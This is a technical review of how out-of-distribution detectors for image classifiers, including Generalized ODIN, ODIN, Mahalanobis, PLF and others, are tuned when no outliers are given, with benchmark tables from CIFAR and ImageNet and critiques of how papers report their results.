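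Papers should report at least one result for a detector tuned on outliers from a different source than the test outliers, as in OD-test. Alongside it, they should report the detector's results with default settings and with the benchmark's usual tuning set. Comparing the three shows how much the detector gains from tuning and how much of that gain depends on tuning with outliers similar to those in the test.

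Averages should come with results for each test dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend showing how results vary across outlier classes and counting failures on artificial images separately. For older test sets, they suggest also reporting results on cleaned versions. A new outlier dataset needs at least a visual check of a random sample. A sample of 400 images is enough to estimate the share of contaminated images to within about five percentage points.

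The same table should include accuracy on ID data and results on blurred or otherwise shifted ID images. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID test data for ImageNet-1K, the near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%.

A paper that reports FPR95 must state whether the errors it counts are ID images or outliers. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged. Wan and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol but define FPR95 as the share of outliers missed. Their AUROC figures for MSP match OpenOOD's to the second decimal place, so their FPR95 figures may also come from OpenOOD and use the opposite definition from the one they state.

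## Tuning without any given out-of-distribution data

OpenOOD uses different classes for its tuning and test outliers, but it still provides outliers for tuning. A developer without them can choose settings from ID data alone, make artificial outliers, or treat some of the training classes as outliers.

### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) changed ODIN so that neither of its settings has to be tuned on outliers. Their network learns a substitute for the temperature, and they choose the perturbation size using ID images.

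Their starting point is that a softmax output takes for granted that the input belongs to one of the classes. If $d_{\text{in}}$ stands for "the input is in-distribution", the probability of class $y$ is really

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution dog. Dividing 9% by 10% gives "dog" a probability of 90%. The 9% would be a much better confidence score, but training a network to predict it directly would require examples of outliers.

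Hsu and colleagues instead built the division into the classifier, so that the logit of class $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Both parts take the penultimate-layer features as input. The divisor $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. In the most robust version, $h_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned vector for class $i$. Training uses the ordinary classification loss on ID data. After training, the detector scores an image by its largest $h_i$ and does not use $g$.

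For example, a familiar image might have $h = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $g = 0.1$, and an unfamiliar one might have $h = (0.45, 0.05, 0.05)$ and $g = 0.05$. Dividing $h$ by $g$ gives logits of 9, 1 and 1 for both images, so softmax assigns the first class 99.9% either way. But the largest $h_i$ differs, at 0.9 for the familiar image and 0.45 for the unfamiliar one. The divisor $g$ works like a temperature that varies with the input.

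The loss does not force $h$ and $g$ to match the two probabilities, and Hsu and colleagues say the structure only encourages it. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine score had an AUROC of about 92% to 94% on six sets of real images. The divisor, which should estimate the chance that an image is in-distribution, had an AUROC between 36% and 54%. The cosine score works well here, but its probabilistic explanation looks doubtful.

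Techapanurak and colleagues developed a very similar classifier at about the same time. It multiplies the cosines by a learned scale, which plays the role of $1/g$. When they fixed the scale instead, AUROC on resized TinyImageNet was highest with a scale of 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100. With a scale of 128, it fell to 62.0% for CIFAR-10. Learning the scale avoids having to choose a value. However, they compared other design decisions on the same TinyImageNet images that they used as a test set. A detector with no settings to tune can therefore still benefit from information about the test outliers through its design.

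For the perturbation, ODIN uses the size $\varepsilon$ that best separates ID images from outliers. Generalized ODIN uses the size that raises the scores of ID validation images the most:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation}} S(\tilde{x})$$

Hsu and colleagues tried six perturbation sizes, each double the previous one, and suggest halving the selected size in case it is too large. The selection rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that perturbation raises in-distribution (ID) scores more than outlier scores. Confirming that this holds for a given network requires more than ID images.

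### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without outliers

Hsu and colleagues also tuned the two older detectors without outliers. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000, gave all layers equal weight in the Mahalanobis detector, and chose both perturbation sizes with their own rule. The table shows the share of outliers a DenseNet caught while accepting 95% of ID images. The first figure in each pair comes from Lee and colleagues, who tuned on images from each test dataset.

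| ID data and test outliers | ODIN, tuned → untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned → untuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 92.4% → 51.9% | 95.0% → 90.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 96.2% → 59.2% | 97.2% → 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 86.2% → 48.7% | 90.8% → 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 42.6% → 59.4% | 86.6% → 82.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 41.2% → 64.0% | 91.4% → 82.6% | 93.8% |
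| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 70.6% → 35.3% | 82.5% → 43.3% | 77.0% |

When tuned without outliers, ODIN lost roughly 40 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector lost much less, except on house numbers with CIFAR-100. Having less information can't explain ODIN's two gains, so they must come from differences between the separately trained networks or between the candidate settings. The same differences may account for part of the losses.

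Hsu and colleagues describe untuned ODIN as significantly better than MSP. That is true for CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 ODIN's AUROC was below MSP's on five of six sets of real images with the DenseNet and on all six with a ResNet. On images of house numbers, the ResNet's AUROC was 63.9% with ODIN and 87.7% with MSP.

A badly chosen perturbation could explain such failures. Tajwar and colleagues found that the best perturbation size for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 worked very poorly for one trained on much less data, and vice versa. When they had no outliers, they left out the perturbation.

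Generalized ODIN also did poorly on outliers that differ from the ID data only in their classes. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings, and used photographs of the other 172 classes as outliers. The AUROC was 75.1% for MSP, 69.8% for Generalized ODIN and 53.6% for the untuned Mahalanobis detector. On sketches of the same 172 classes, Generalized ODIN did better than MSP (89.1% against 81.8%).

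Unlike the original ODIN, Generalized ODIN requires training a new classifier, which can be less accurate. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.5% to 75.8% with a ResNet and from 77.0% to 75.9% with a DenseNet.

### Using the same ID images for tuning and testing

In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019, later revised), Macêdo, Ren and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the CIFAR validation images twice, first to help choose the perturbation size and then as the ID examples in the test. This may have inflated the results. Macêdo and colleagues think the tuning images should have been taken from the training set, which would presumably have lowered both accuracy and detection performance.

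*Generalized ODIN* supports the factual part of this objection, since it describes using the ID validation set in both roles. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) repeats the criticism in the same words, and Hsu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The effect is probably small. The rule favors a size that raises the scores of the test images, but it chooses among only six sizes and uses no outliers, labels or test metric. Another large sample of ID images would probably lead to the same choice. Dividing the existing validation images into a tuning half and a test half would have removed the effect without shrinking the training set.

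### Tuning on noise and adversarial images

Developers can keep the usual tuning procedure by using artificial outliers. ReAct and VRA used Gaussian noise as the outliers in their ImageNet experiments. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) describes tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on a broader mixture of noise and altered in-distribution images, much like the set that Hendrycks and colleagues used to tune Outlier Exposure.

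Adversarial images are another option. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classification loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Lee and colleagues used such images to tune both detectors in 2018, although Mondal and colleagues present the idea as new to outlier detection.

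Tuning this way can fail badly, as it did for the Mahalanobis detector when a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on house numbers. On the same pair of datasets, ODIN's AUROC fell from 93.9% to 72.0%, below MSP's 79.5%. Macêdo and colleagues reached 85.3% on this pair with IsoMax, a training loss that uses distances to learned class centers and requires no tuning for each dataset.

*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) gives more encouraging evidence for a different detector, which scores each channel of a network's features separately. On CIFAR-100, the channels that detected adversarial images well also tended to detect real outliers well. A developer could therefore learn from adversarial images which channels to rely on, at least for this detector.

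Artificial outliers also have settings to choose. Techapanurak and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues never explain how to choose the strength of the adversarial change. A developer who uses noise must likewise decide how strong to make it.

### Tuning on classes left out of training

Mondal and colleagues first tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, using a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change, so a published ranking may hold only for the tuning set used to produce it. This result extends the earlier finding for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector to newer methods.

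Their remedy is to make the tuning outliers from the training data. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Choose $M$ of the ten classes at random and leave them out.
2. Train a new ResNet-18 on the remaining classes.
3. Build several balanced tuning sets, with the remaining classes as ID data and the missing classes as outliers.
4. Repeat these steps with ten random seeds for every $M$ from 1 to 5, which gives 50 networks.
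5. For each $M$, search for the detector settings with the highest average AUROC.
6. Draw new tuning sets, measure the average again, and keep the $M$ with the best result.
7. Apply its settings to the original network, trained on all ten classes.

In step 5, Bayesian optimization looks for the settings $\phi$ that maximize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi)$$

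where $i$ runs over the $N = 10$ networks for one value of $M$ and $j$ over the $S$ tuning sets for each network. A single network trained without cats would favor settings that detect cats. Averaging over many choices of missing classes makes the settings depend less on any one of them.

The number of classes to leave out is a compromise, because the tuning outliers lack variety if it is too small and the new networks differ too much from the original if it is too large.

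Step 6 is the least convincing part of the procedure. Each value of $M$ produces its own detection task, and the highest AUROC may come from the easiest task. On ImageNet-200, the procedure chose to leave out 10 classes when tuning PLF, the detector with seven settings. PLF's average AUROC on the real test outliers was 87.1%, the lowest for any of the four values tried, compared with 88.0% for 30 classes. The procedure also chose the worst value for ASH and a value tied for worst for the nearest-neighbor detector (KNN). In all three cases, the AUROC was less than one percentage point below that of the best value.

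### Comparison with artificial outliers

Mondal and colleagues compared their method, which leaves out classes, with tuning on Gaussian noise and on FGSM images, each at three strengths. The table counts the OpenOOD test sets on which their method had the highest AUROC of the three, based on the values in the paper.

| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-10 (of 6) | CIFAR-100 (of 6) | ImageNet-200 (of 5) | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 (of 5) | ImageNet-1K, MobileNet (of 5) |
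|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ASH | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| VRA | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PLF | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

PLF, which has the most settings, benefited most consistently. The paper's text reports wins for PLF on all five test sets with ImageNet-1K and ResNet-50, but the figures show three. Some of the other wins are negligible. KNN's six wins on CIFAR-10 were each by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the tuning method hardly mattered for KNN on that dataset.

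For PLF, the choice could matter a great deal. These are its AUROC figures averaged over the test sets:

| ID dataset | Noise | Adversarial images | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.5% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the artificial outliers. Mondal and colleagues chose both $M$ and the strength of the noise or adversarial change by the AUROC on freshly drawn tuning sets. This favors artificial outliers that are easy to detect, which probably give the least information about where to set a detector's limits.

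### Comparison with given outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with OpenOOD's standard tuning sets. The table shows AUROC first after tuning on the given outliers, then after tuning on left-out classes.

| ID data and test outliers | ReAct | VRA | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.1% → 87.5% | 88.9% → 87.4% | 89.7% → 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.4% → 91.0% | 92.1% → 91.6% | 92.7% → 90.6% |
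| ImageNet-200, near | 81.9% → 82.5% | 82.2% → 82.3% | 82.2% → 82.7% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 92.3% → 90.9% | 93.5% → 92.6% | 93.2% → 90.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 77.4% → 77.4% | 77.8% → 75.3% | 76.8% → 78.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 93.7% → 92.6% | 94.9% → 91.9% | 95.3% → 91.9% |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable. That is fair for ReAct, which gained slightly on CIFAR-10, but PLF lost about three percentage points on near outliers for CIFAR-10 and on far outliers for both ImageNet datasets. Left-out classes are the best of the three substitutes for PLF, but they don't fully replace the given outliers. Leakage may explain some of the gap, because OpenOOD's tuning images come from the same sources as some of its test images.

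### Near outliers, transfer and cost

The missing classes come from the same collection as the ID data and share its style, so they can only stand in for near outliers. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector that catches these harder cases to catch far outliers too. On ImageNet, though, all five of their detectors did worse on far outliers when tuned on the missing classes than when tuned on the given outliers.

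On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, PLF did better on surface textures when tuned on noise (95.4%) than when tuned on left-out classes (90.3%). Tuning on noise gave worse results on SSB-hard, a set of near outliers (64.5%, against 73.8% with left-out classes). Combining both kinds of tuning outliers might therefore work better than using either alone.

Near outliers alone could be a particularly poor guide for tuning ODIN. When Liang and colleagues used left-out CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the best settings made ODIN almost the same as MSP, so a developer who chose those settings would lose most of ODIN's advantage over MSP on far outliers.

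The method also assumes that settings chosen on one group of networks suit another. With five CIFAR-10 classes left out, a network has half the original network's classes and training data. VRA and PLF express their thresholds as percentiles of the ID activations, which should help the thresholds work on other networks. But VRA's added constant and PLF's heights are fixed numbers, and may not suit a network whose activations are larger or smaller. Tajwar and colleagues' results with ODIN show that the best setting can change considerably when only the amount of training data changes.

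The main practical drawback is the need for retraining. The experiments used 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet-1K architecture. Mondal and colleagues report about 30 minutes per experiment on their workstation, but warn that the method could take a lot of computation for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. Retraining also requires the training data, which a developer who downloads a finished model may not have. They tested only convolutional networks.

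AUTOFOLD, from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tunes a detector called FOLD without retraining. FOLD measures how sharply the energy score curves as an input's features change. The paper found that the loss curves more sharply for outliers than for ID data. To choose the exponent that controls how strongly FOLD normalizes the features, AUTOFOLD masks logits of ID images and treats the results as outliers. This takes much less compute than training dozens of networks, but the artificial outliers derive from ID images and may not resemble the inputs the detector will have to reject.
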